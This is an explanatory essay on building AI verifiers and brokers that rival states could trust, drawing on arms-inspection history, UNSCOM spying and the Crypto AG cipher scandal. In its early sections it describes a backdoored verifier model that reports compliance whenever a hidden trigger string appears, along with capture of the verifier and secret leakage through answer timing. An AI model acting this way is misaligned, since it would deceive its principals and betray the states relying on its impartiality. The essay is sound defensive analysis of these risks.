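# Building AI systems that rival states would trust as verifiers and brokers

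## The task of a shared AI verifier or broker

A shared AI verifier is an AI system that two or more rival states rely on to judge whether each is keeping an agreement. A shared AI broker helps such states reach an agreement or settles their disputes about one.

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation, because both think larger systems would be dangerous. Each state has dozens of data centres, whose records (which programs ran, on which chips, for how long) would show whether it kept to the cap. The same records would also expose weapons research, code-breaking and private companies' trade secrets, so neither state will hand them over to the other. Instead, they put an AI system in a sealed room, feed it both sets of records, and let it report each month only whether each state kept to the cap, so that neither sees the other's records.

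If this works, each state gets the one fact it needs and reveals almost nothing else. But each state has reason to fear that the system serves the other. An engineer from State A might have made it overlook State A's largest site, or leak State B's secrets through tiny variations in the timing of the monthly answer. Even a system that nobody has tampered with can check only the records it receives, so a state that falsifies its logs or runs an undeclared data centre could still pass.

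### Verifiers, mediators and arbitrators

The system in the sealed room is a verifier, since its job is to establish a fact. "Broker" covers two other jobs. A mediator carries proposals between the parties and looks for terms both would accept, but either party can refuse. An arbitrator decides a dispute, and the parties have promised beforehand to accept the decision.

The same two states might need all three. They first had to agree on the cap. Say that State A, which is ahead in AI, would privately accept any cap of 60 units or more, while State B would accept anything up to 80. In public, State A demands 100 and State B demands 40, so the talks look hopeless, even though any cap from 60 to 80 would suit both. If both states confided their real limits to a mediator, it could propose 70. Later, State A stops a training run halfway, restarts it from the half-finished system, and counts the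 halves as two separate runs, each under the cap. The two states agree on what happened but disagree about whether the treaty allows it, so no record can settle the dispute. An arbitrator would have to decide, and some arbitration bodies have begun to try AI in that role for commercial disputes.

A shared AI verifier or broker acts for at least two parties, its principals, whose interests are opposed, whereas a lawyer in a lawsuit ordinarily acts for only one. The principals have to trust the system to be accurate and impartial, to keep secrets and to resist capture, though how much each of these matters depends on the job.

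A verifier needs accuracy above all. It can err by raising a false alarm, which accuses a party that complied, or by missing a violation, which clears a party that did not. Small error rates matter more than they seem to. If a verifier checks 100 sites a month and raises a false alarm at one in every hundred compliant sites, it will wrongly accuse somebody about once a month. If one of the 100 sites is breaking the cap and the verifier has a 90% chance of catching it, about half of the alarms will still be false, yet a government that receives one will have to decide whether to risk a crisis over it. Making the verifier less sensitive reduces false alarms but generally causes it to miss more violations.

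A verifier could be equally accurate about both states and still favour State A, if most of its mistakes about State A were missed violations and most of its mistakes about State B were false alarms.

For a mediator, secrecy matters more than precision. The parties can turn down a bad proposal, but if State A learned that State B would go as high as 80, it would hold out for 80. Bias in a mediator is also hard to spot. A mediator could favor State A by always proposing 78, or State B by always proposing 62, and neither state would have an obvious reason to complain, because both would accept either number. An arbitrator has less to hide, because each side normally sees the other's arguments. But its impartiality matters more, since the loser has given up the right to reject the ruling.

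Capture means that one principal, or an outsider, gains control of the system while it still appears to serve everyone. It can happen when engineers build or update the system, or through the people who run it. Capture threatens all three jobs and is hard to test for, because a captured verifier could give correct answers for years and then a false one on the one occasion that mattered to whoever controlled it.

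### Hosts, inspectors and models

An inspection has a host, whose site or records are examined, and an inspector, who examines them. Under a mutual agreement, each state plays both roles, so it wants the equipment to reveal as little as possible when it is the host but catch every violation when it is the inspector. Both states must accept the same machine in both roles.

An AI system differs from a scale or a radiation counter in how it is made. Its behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. Developers don't write the weights by hand but produce them by training the model. Software runs the model on a great many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the output moves closer to what the trainers want. A patient expert can read an ordinary program's source code and work out, at least in principle, what it will do. With a large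 model, however, researchers can learn something by examining the weights, but nobody can yet use them to certify that the model will behave well in every case.

That opacity is why backdoors worry anyone who would rely on a rival's model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the maker of a device or model plants in it and that only the maker knows how to trigger. In the example of the cap, the maker might have trained the model to report "cap kept" whenever a log file contained a certain meaningless string of characters. Testers who did not know the string would be very unlikely to find it by chance.

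### Why AI might do the job

AI might make possible some agreements that states now fail to reach, which is a reason to use it despite these dangers rather than leave the work to people. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, observes that decision-makers sometimes all favour an agreement but do not make it because they cannot trust one another to follow it. Better verification would remove that obstacle, and the essay suggests that AI could improve monitoring systems or serve as "arms inspectors who could be trusted not to leak sensitive information". The essay also argues that AI could help with negotiations, which often miss the best available deal when time is short, when many parties take part, or when the parties cannot speak openly. AI tools could handle more material, process private information in confidence, search a very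 large range of agreements, and estimate how different coalitions would regard each one.

One attraction of an AI verifier is the volume of records it could read. A human team with a week on site reads a sample of the records and interviews some of the staff. An AI system could read every log from every data centre, and do so again the next month.

The other part is that an AI system's operators could wipe its memory once it had delivered its answer, whereas a human inspector goes home knowing what was in the building and can be questioned by their own government. Forethought does not make this argument, but it is probably the best reason to think that an AI inspector could keep secrets that a human one could not. The argument depends on proof that the wipe took place. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists memory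 wipes among the components the firm is working on. It also lists proof of secure erasure, which is evidence that a device no longer holds what was in its memory, among the supporting technologies that some verification schemes need.

But wiping the system also erases the evidence of how it reached its verdict, which a state accused of breaking the cap will want to see. The two states could keep a sealed copy of the model and the records so that they could rerun the check in a dispute, but this would create a permanent store of both sides' secrets, which is roughly what the wipe was meant to avoid. Wiping also doesn't protect against anything that leaks beforehand, either in the answer itself or alongside it.

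Forethought's suggestion about arms inspectors takes up a few lines of a longer essay on which AI applications people should try to speed up. It depends mainly on the claim that such systems "could be trusted", but the essay does not describe how a rival government would come to trust them. The essay does warn that coordination technology might help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments might encourage extortion or fix humanity's choices too early. These warnings are directly relevant to another of its ideas, that sufficiently robust AI systems might enforce some treaty provisions as well as check them. Someone who took control of an AI enforcer could have it act on a false finding before anyone had checked it, whereas the victim's own intelligence services may contradict a false report from a system that only verifies.

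Forethought also argues that the order in which capabilities arrive can matter a great deal, and that deliberate effort might bring a useful application forward by months or, in some cases, years. The order matters for a shared verifier because states that want to cap a dangerous kind of AI need the verifier before anyone builds the system the cap is meant to prevent.

### The state of diplomacy at the end of 2026

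The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but have not announced any agreement that a shared system would verify. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, with the next round of talks due in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and its science policy director, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's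 *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side had explained how that would work when Udinmwen (2026) wrote about it on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the separate AI dialogue as set for that month. Researchers at leading AI developers had pressed for something more technical in July, when they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as Fortune (2026)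 reported.

The July appeal does not mention verification. Amodo reads it as a call for verification tools. This is a natural reading, since neither country is likely to slow down on the other's word alone, but Amodo builds such tools and so has an interest in reading it that way.

A dialogue and an alert channel do not need a shared verifier, because each government decides what to tell the other and nobody checks it. A verifier for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, by contrast, would have to establish facts such as whether a human really approved an operation, and the evidence would be in some of the most secret records a military keeps.

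There may be no treaty for such a system to verify. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judges that binding agreements with strong enforcement are "probably not possible right now". Sheehan proposes that each country reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does, and use talks to share testing methods and learn how well the other side understands the dangers. This approach requires neither trust nor a verifier, though Sheehan concedes that it may prove insufficient. Forethought's reasoning suggests that binding agreements are not yet possible partly because there is no trusted way to check compliance. Both positions could be right, in which case the tools for checking would have to come before the demand for them. Amodo recommends something close to this and points to the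 nuclear precedent, including the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

No shared AI verifier exists today. The closest work is at the pilot stage, and most of it concerns the evidence a verifier would need. Amodo is building a trial system on a single rack of Nvidia's H200 chips that records network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check whether the chips did what their operator declared. The claims Amodo hopes to make checkable are narrow, for instance that a set of chips is running finished models rather than training new ones, or that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat such mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. There are also proposals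 for a confidential AI auditor and for a data centre that both sides could check.

### Four questions for any verifier or broker

States have long relied on other kinds of verifiers and brokers, and the same four questions apply to a human inspector, a sealed instrument and an AI model.

Whoever builds the verifier or broker has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor. A supplier from a neutral country removes this danger only if the supplier really is neutral.

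It matters who can inspect the system. The host needs to know that the equipment will not leak information, while the inspector needs to know that it measures and reports truthfully, so an examination that satisfies one may do little for the other. With an AI model, it also matters whether they can study its weights or only ask it questions.

Inspecting the system doesn't settle who controls it afterwards. Someone has to supply the power, repair the hardware, install updates and decide when to switch it off. If one party's technicians replace the model after an inspection, the other parties can learn little about the new model from that inspection.

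A shared verifier's verdict reveals some information, and the way the system delivers it may reveal more. A state that inspects the model closely enough to rule out a backdoor may also learn which kinds of cheating the model fails to detect.

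## Human inspectors and mediators accepted by both sides

For decades the Soviet Union refused to admit American arms inspectors because, as The American Conservative recounts, it feared they would be spies. It relented in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the two countries agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For the next 13 years American inspectors lived outside the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Each government had to assume that the other's inspectors would report home everything they saw, but accepted this because the two sides had agreed in great detail on what the inspectors would be able to see.

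### Votkinsk and Magna

The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, a missile the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which remained legal. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-25 had three stages instead of two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20. Negotiators designed the inspections around these differences, according to the official American history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gate, but could not go inside.

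At the gate, the checks became more intrusive as the cargo became more suspicious. A vehicle too small or too light to carry a banned missile could drive on. If the Soviet side declared that a railcar held a missile, the Americans could weigh it, measure it and take an X-ray image through the canister. Eight times a year they could also pick a canister and have it opened. The plant's managers did not know which ones the Americans would pick, so hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would always have risked discovery.

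The plant at Magna had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987, before the treaty was signed, so there was little for the Soviet inspectors to catch. They watched 400 to 500 vehicles enter and leave each week, and used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to look for cargo as big as a Pershing's first stage. The United States had opened the plant to inspection for the sake of reciprocity. Whatever one side did at its own plant affected what happened at the other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Magna to see how the Soviet team was being treated, because Soviet officials kept raising the subject.

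The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, gave the host considerable power over the people it admitted. The host could reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days. If it decided that an inspector had broken the rules, it could notify the other side, which then had to remove that person from the country at once. Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment at the border, and both sides had to be present to open the store where it was kept. An inspector and an escort signed every measurement, and the host could add comments to the monthly report. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists also reprints, an American nurse at Votkinsk described 30 people living on about two and a half acres. She wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave and were often refused.

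Under the protocol, inspectors could disclose information only with permission from the state that had sent them. The protocol did not try to stop them from telling that state what they learned, so the host protected its secrets by keeping them out of the inspectors' sight.

The worst dispute was about CargoScan, the American X-ray system that measured the second stage of a missile inside its railcar. Soviet officials had seen a full-scale model of the proposed equipment in New Mexico in April 1988, but in early 1990 they still objected to its safety procedures, the rules for operating it jointly, and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. The car sat under American watch for eight days before plant officials announced that it was leaving and that more would follow without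 a scan. The Americans invoked their right to have the canister opened, and it was, but two more railcars left that day with only a manual inspection. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, and by the end of March CargoScan was running under modified procedures.

The human inspectors had started work 20 months earlier, on their first day at Votkinsk. Ordinary construction caused much of CargoScan's delay, but the final dispute was over what the machine recorded and who decided how to run it. An AI verifier would raise the same questions in a far harder form. The episode also shows the value of a second method, because without the right to open a canister, the Americans could not have looked inside the first railcar.

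The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had carried out 1,391 inspections under the INF Treaty by the time inspections ended in 2001, 851 by the American side and 540 by the Soviet and Russian side, according to the Acronym Institute. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty or of the later treaties on long-range weapons. A violation that nobody discovered would not appear in such a survey.

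The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the American agency responsible for the inspections credited them with building a "growing trust" that had survived changes in the political climate. That trust broke down during the war in Ukraine. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), Russia halted inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Reciprocity gives each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, but when one side stops, the other usually does too.

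### UNSCOM in Iraq

The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that Scott Ritter, a Marine lieutenant, was among the Americans who arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988. He later joined the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons and to monitor its factories afterwards. Iraq had accepted the inspections as part of a ceasefire and was under sanctions. It had no inspectors in other countries' factories, so it could not retaliate in kind if it was treated badly.

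UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom national governments lent and paid, according to United Nations (2000). Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that the Security Council had not wanted a permanent bureaucracy. The arrangement supplied experts quickly, but most of them would eventually go back to work for the governments that had sent them.

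The spying began because inspectors needed to find weapons that Iraq was hiding. The security units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for the weapons would also learn how to find him. Ekeus approved the listening in 1996. According to a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, inspectors carried commercial scanners around Iraq, and intelligence services in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. In March 1998 the United States took over and installed automatic receivers that sent the signals to its National Security Agency. It gave UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his deputy what it considered relevant and kept the rest.

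American officials confirmed this account, but called the additional intelligence a bonus and said it had been little use against the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not tell whether the United States was sharing everything relevant. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the agency's headquarters and see the raw material.

The US government never confirmed a more serious allegation. On 2 March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out two differences from the radio operation: UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and they collected military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Ekeus and Butler both denied knowing about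 them. Ritter alleged that a team with nine CIA officials might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

No inspection of UNSCOM's equipment or staff revealed any of this. Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that Washington was withholding the intercepts. The following January, sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General spoke to reporters, and *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) was one of the first published accounts. Ekeus told Lynch that inspectors had signed contracts promising never to give their findings to their own governments. Such a contract does little when a government controls the receiver. By 2002 Ekeus was saying that the United States and other powers had used the inspections for their own purposes, including tracking Saddam Hussein, as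 The Irish Times reported in *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. The revelations did not drive them out, but they did destroy UNSCOM's chance of going back. Its credibility "may have been fatally undermined", according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Butler did not seek another term, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). Most of the new inspectors were to be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. They did not enter Iraq until November 2002, nearly four years after their predecessors had left.

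Iraq had its own reasons to obstruct inspectors, and the Arms Control Association describes the spying allegations as an excuse that Iraq exploited. But the excuse was much stronger because the allegations were true. A state that secretly exploits a shared verifier gives any state that is cheating a respectable reason to reject the verifier's findings.

The two cases also differ in what the inspectors were looking for. Ekeus said that UNSCOM's routine visits to declared factories led to hardly any confrontations, and that the confrontations came when inspectors searched for sites Iraq had not declared. The inspectors at Votkinsk did only the routine kind of work. An AI system that checks the logs of declared data centres would resemble the Votkinsk inspectors. One that searches for undeclared data centres would need to know much more about the country, and much of what it learned would interest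 a military planner.

### Algeria and the hostages in Tehran

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and 52 Americans were held for 444 days. Iran's leaders refused to negotiate directly with American officials, so from November 1980 Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the two sides. Algeria looked after Iran's interests in Washington and had working relations with the United States. Its war of independence against France had also given it standing among the revolutionaries in Tehran.

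The Algerians delivered messages, pressed each government on what its proposals meant, and explained to the Iranians what an American president could and could not legally do. In December, Iran asked for guarantees worth $24 billion. Under the final agreement, the United States transferred just under $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets, most of which went to repay or secure Iran's bank debts.

Even then, neither government would sign a joint document or move first. Algeria solved the first problem by issuing declarations in its own name on 19 January 1981. These set out what each side had promised, and each government accepted them separately. The second problem was solved by holding the money in an account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank, until Algeria certified that the 52 Americans had left Iran. They flew out the next day. Algeria thus served as verifier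 as well as mediator, but it had to verify only one fact, which was publicly visible.

Algeria's skillful mediation made the agreement possible, but both governments already wanted a deal. Iraq had invaded Iran in September, which left Tehran short of money and allies, and Ronald Reagan was about to replace Jimmy Carter, with whom Iran had spent months negotiating.

### The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal

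The Algerian declarations also set up a tribunal in The Hague to decide the claims of American citizens and companies against Iran, along with certain disputes between the governments. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine members. Those six choose the other three, and an outside authority fills the remaining seats if they cannot agree. Most cases went to a three-member chamber made up of an American appointee, an Iranian appointee and a chair from a third country.

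The rules require all the arbitrators to be impartial, but no one expected the national appointees to be indifferent to the outcome. Their presence assured each government that someone who understood its case would take part in the private deliberations and would notice if the others ignored it. But an award needed two votes out of three, so the neutral chair had to bargain for the support of at least one colleague. In the *Economy Forms* case of 1983, the American arbitrator Howard Holtzmann joined an award he considered too small, explaining that something was better than nothing.

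Even the neutral arbitrators came under suspicion. Iran tried to remove one of them, the Swedish judge Nils Mangård, in 1982, but the outside authority rejected the challenge. In September 1984, two Iranian arbitrators physically attacked him at the tribunal. Proceedings stopped for months until Iran replaced the two men.

The tribunal ordered Iran to pay American claimants more than $2 billion, and it survived partly because Iran could not easily withhold the money. The declarations placed $1 billion of Iranian assets in a special account for paying awards, which Iran had to top up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Rival states could copy the tribunal's structure with AI by each supplying one model to a panel and agreeing on a third. But they would still have to find a third model that both trusted, and it would cast the deciding vote in every contested case.

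### Can a biased mediator be more credible?

Algeria's good standing in Tehran may have helped it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator with some bias can be more believable than a neutral one when it tells the side it favours to make a concession. Both sides know that a neutral mediator who only wants peace has a reason to exaggerate the other side's determination.

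Suppose State A and State B are dividing 100 units, and State A can offer State B either 40 or 60. If State B is resolute, it will reject 40 and the talks will collapse, leaving State A with the equivalent of 20. If it is not resolute, it will accept either offer. State A thinks there is a 30% chance that State B is resolute. Offering 60 would leave State A with 40 for certain. Offering 40 would give it a 70% chance of 60 and a 30% chance of 20, which averages 48. So State A offers 40 and accepts a 30% risk of collapse.

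Now add a mediator with its own evidence about State B. The evidence points to resolve one time in three, and State B is then 70% likely to be resolute. Otherwise, the likelihood is 10%. State A wants to know what the evidence shows because its best choice depends on it. If the evidence points to resolve, offering 40 is worth an average of 32, so State A should concede. If not, offering 40 is worth an average of 56, so State A should hold firm.

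A mediator who cares only about reaching a settlement will warn State A every time. Even when the mediator's evidence suggests that State B would give way, there is a 10% risk of collapse if State A holds firm, and a false warning would remove that risk if State A believed it. State A understands this and ignores the warnings, so the risk of collapse stays at 30%. A mediator who also cares how much State A gets has a reason not to lie, because a false warning reduces what State A gets by 16 units on average, from 56 to 40. Unless this mediator values a settlement at more than 160 units, it will tell the truth, so State A can believe it and concede when warned. The risk of collapse then falls to about 7%, and State A's average rises to nearly 51. State B may gain as well, because it gets its 60 units more often when it is resolute, which is one reason it might accept a mediator who favours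 its rival.

The argument depends on the mediator having evidence of its own. State B has strong reason to hide weakness from a mediator friendly to State A and to pretend to be resolute. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay showed in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010) that a mediator who only relays what the parties say may achieve no more than they could by talking directly. This is a problem for an AI mediator whose only information comes from the two governments.

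Studies of real conflicts disagree about whether a mediator's bias helps. Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) found that mediators biased towards one party succeeded more often, as did those who supplied information. Isak Svensson's *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers* (2007) found that in civil wars, mediators who favoured the government made a settlement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels did not. Robert Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) found that biased mediators could be effective but that impartial ones generally did better. Bernd Beber's *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) reached a similar conclusion after accounting for how different kinds of mediator take on different kinds of conflict. Researchers also have to infer bias from evidence such as alliances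 and trade, which are only rough guides to what a particular envoy wanted. Overall, the evidence suggests that bias does not disqualify a mediator and sometimes helps.

Extending that conclusion to verifiers would be a mistake. Kydd's later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), considers a mediator who has to reassure each side that the other will keep its word. In that role, the even-handed mediator is the one who can be believed. A verifier's job is much closer to giving that reassurance than to urging a friend to give ground.

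### What an AI could offer instead

Reciprocity would carry over to AI systems most easily, because it depended on the relationship between governments rather than on the inspectors themselves. Two states could run identical AI systems at each other's sites, and each would know that interfering with the other's system would invite interference with its own. Judging by Magna, the sites need not be equally important. A single system serving both states would offer less of this protection, because neither state could retaliate by restricting the other's copy.

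An AI system can build up a reputation, but it would be fragile. A model with unchanged weights is in some ways more consistent than a person, who can be bribed or grow resentful. But an update can change a model's behavior without changing its name, and years of honest results would not rule out a planted backdoor. Algeria also stood to lose its standing with both governments if it cheated either one. An AI system has no comparable stake, so any deterrent would have to target whoever built or operated it.

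A model also has no career to lose, so the threat of dismissal and disgrace, which deters human inspectors and arbitrators, would not deter it as far as anyone knows. But it also has no job to return to in a ministry at home that might reward it for a favour, and UNSCOM's history shows why that is an advantage. The model's developers may still have such a job waiting for them.

A host could easily expel an AI system by switching it off, but the effect would be greater than at Votkinsk, where expulsion removed one person and the other inspectors carried on. If both states rely on one model and either rejects it, every copy is removed at once, and verification stops until they agree on a replacement. A host that wanted to pause inspections could find a reason to object to the model.

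An AI system's memory might be an advantage over a human inspector's, provided that its operators could prove they had wiped it after each inspection. The Soviet objections to CargoScan's magnetic tapes suggest that a host state would want this settled before it let the system inspect anything.

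## Crypto AG, the neutral supplier secretly owned by two intelligence services

Two rivals that cannot trust each other's engineers might order their verifier from a company in a neutral country. Many governments reasoned similarly when buying cipher machines, which scramble diplomatic and military messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. By most accounts, more than a hundred governments bought machines from Crypto AG, a firm in Zug, Switzerland. From 1970, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the firm and could break the encryption of many of the machines it exported.

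### From a private understanding to secret ownership

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine that the US Army adopted. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, he later moved his business to Switzerland because taxes were lower and export rules looser. Swedish intelligence had objected to sales to countries such as Indonesia and Egypt. His Swiss company, Crypto AG, opened in 1952.

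After the war, American codebreakers could read most countries' secret messages, largely because so many of them used Hagelin's equipment. The Americans feared they would be unable to read messages encrypted with his next model, the CX-52. In January 1950 William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin, proposed paying him $700,000 to sell only machines the Americans could read and let the CIA control sales of the secure model. An American committee rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin, but he behaved as if it had been accepted. He told the Americans who his customers were and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52. The National Security Archive (2020) traces this "gentlemen's understanding" to a meeting at a Washington club in 1951. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, also wrote operating manuals for some of the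 machines so that customers would not use them at full strength.

Nobody put the understanding in writing, and Hagelin did not always keep to it. In 1957, tired of the restrictions, he secretly sold 347 of the new machines to countries on the forbidden list. Owning the company offered firmer control, and in June 1970, as Hagelin was retiring, the CIA and the BND bought it for $5.75 million and took half each.

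To save tax, Hagelin had already placed the company under a Liechtenstein holding company whose shares belonged to whoever held the certificates, a structure that could also hide the new owners. A local law firm acted as the apparent owner and did not discuss its clients' affairs. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring explain in *Operation Rubicon* that very few people knew who the new owners were, and that most of the company's employees did not.

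The BND sold its half to the CIA for $17 million in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA kept the company until 2018, when it sold off the assets. In February 2020 the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published the story, using leaked CIA and BND documents.

### How weak machines passed their customers' checks

A cipher machine of this general type produces a stream of key letters and adds one key letter to each letter of the message. If the letters are written as numbers, and the message letter is 3 and the key letter is 20, the machine sends 23. The recipient's machine, set up identically, produces the same 20 and subtracts it. As long as the key is unpredictable and never repeats, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the 23.

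If the key repeats, two messages will eventually use the same stretch of it. Suppose the first message has a 3 where the second has a 5. The machine sends 23 and 25, which differ by 2, just as the original letters do, because the key cancels out. A codebreaker can now guess a likely word in one message and check whether it produces sensible text in the other.

The weakened machines reportedly produced a key that looked random but followed a pattern the NSA's computers could find. A customer who studied a few thousand letters of output would have seen nothing odd. Counting the machine's possible settings would not have revealed the flaw either, because a large number of settings protects only against an attacker who has to try them one by one.

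Crypto AG's machines encrypted and decrypted every message correctly, which was the only test most customers could run every day. The weakness was in the mathematics of the encryption, not in a secret switch. The machines sent nothing to Washington, so the owners had to intercept the messages separately to exploit the weakness.

### What the owners learned

Estimates of the number of customer countries range from just over sixty (Dobson and colleagues) to about 130. Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican were customers, and so were NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. According to the CIA's internal history, the operation at times supplied over 40% of everything the NSA decoded from cipher machines, and about 90% of the BND's diplomatic reporting. In a passage reported by The Daily Beast, the CIA also wrote that governments were paying "for the privilege of having their most secret communications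 read". The CIA was describing its own side's success, so the percentages may be too high, but nobody seriously disputes that the operation was very large.

In 1978, while President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David, the NSA was reading Egyptian messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines. The US government therefore knew Egypt's negotiating position whether or not Egypt chose to share it. The talks led to a peace treaty the following year, so secret knowledge of one side's position does not necessarily wreck a mediation.

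Knowledge of the weakness spread beyond Crypto AG's owners. West Germany belonged to a secret codebreaking alliance with Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, and its members shared details of the weakened ciphers. During the Falklands War of 1982, the Dutch passed what they knew about Argentina's machines to Britain. Anyone skilled enough to find a planted weakness can also exploit it. ZDF's research indicates that East German and Soviet intelligence were also reading Turkish diplomatic messages in the 1980s, but Turkey bought from several suppliers, so this does not prove that they had broken Crypto AG's machines.

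The Soviet Union and China, the states with the most to fear from American codebreakers, never bought from the company despite its Swiss neutrality.

### Warning signs and what customers did about them

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development, the first known insider to report the scheme, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and that it was deliberately weakening machines meant for export. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, the army's signals office proposed to obtain a suspect machine from abroad and analyse it. It obtained one from a neighbouring country only in 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor conclusively refute the allegation. It had found that the machine's circuits did not match the description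 in the user documentation, but it then turned to the machines that Switzerland itself used.

Customers also had hints that their messages were being read. Late in the Falklands War, Argentina realised that someone was reading its messages and began to change its keys much more often. This made the codebreakers' work harder but did not change the machines' design. In April 1986 Ronald Reagan announced that he had proof of Libya's role in the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, and newspapers reported that the proof came from decoded Libyan messages.

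Iran acted more forcefully, arresting Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in Tehran in March 1992 and interrogating him for nine months about espionage. Bühler did not know that the machines were weak, so he had nothing to confess. The company posted bail of about $1 million with money from the BND, and he came home in January 1993. Crypto AG then dismissed him and tried to make him repay the bail. Bühler took his suspicions to the press, and former employees told reporters that the company had rigged its machines.

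According to the CIA's history, as reported by the *Washington Post*, several governments cancelled or suspended their contracts during the 1990s. Iran soon resumed buying, even though it had just jailed the salesman. Customers who suspected the machines still had to work out which ones to buy instead. A fact sheet that Swiss intelligence gave GPDel in 2007 stated that many manufacturers built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. A government without good cryptologists could have replaced one compromised supplier with another without knowing it.

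Most of the victims said little even after 2020. Swissinfo wrote that any comment by a victim "would have been an admission of its own negligence". Such silence protects a dishonest supplier, because each customer has to discover the problem alone.

### What the Swiss government knew

The Swiss federal police investigated again in 1994, after the Bühler story broke. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers, but only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had heard only rumours. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but admitted in their final report of May 1995 that they had not established who the real owners were. Two years later, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarising the inconclusive result, which its salesmen could presumably have shown to worried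 customers.

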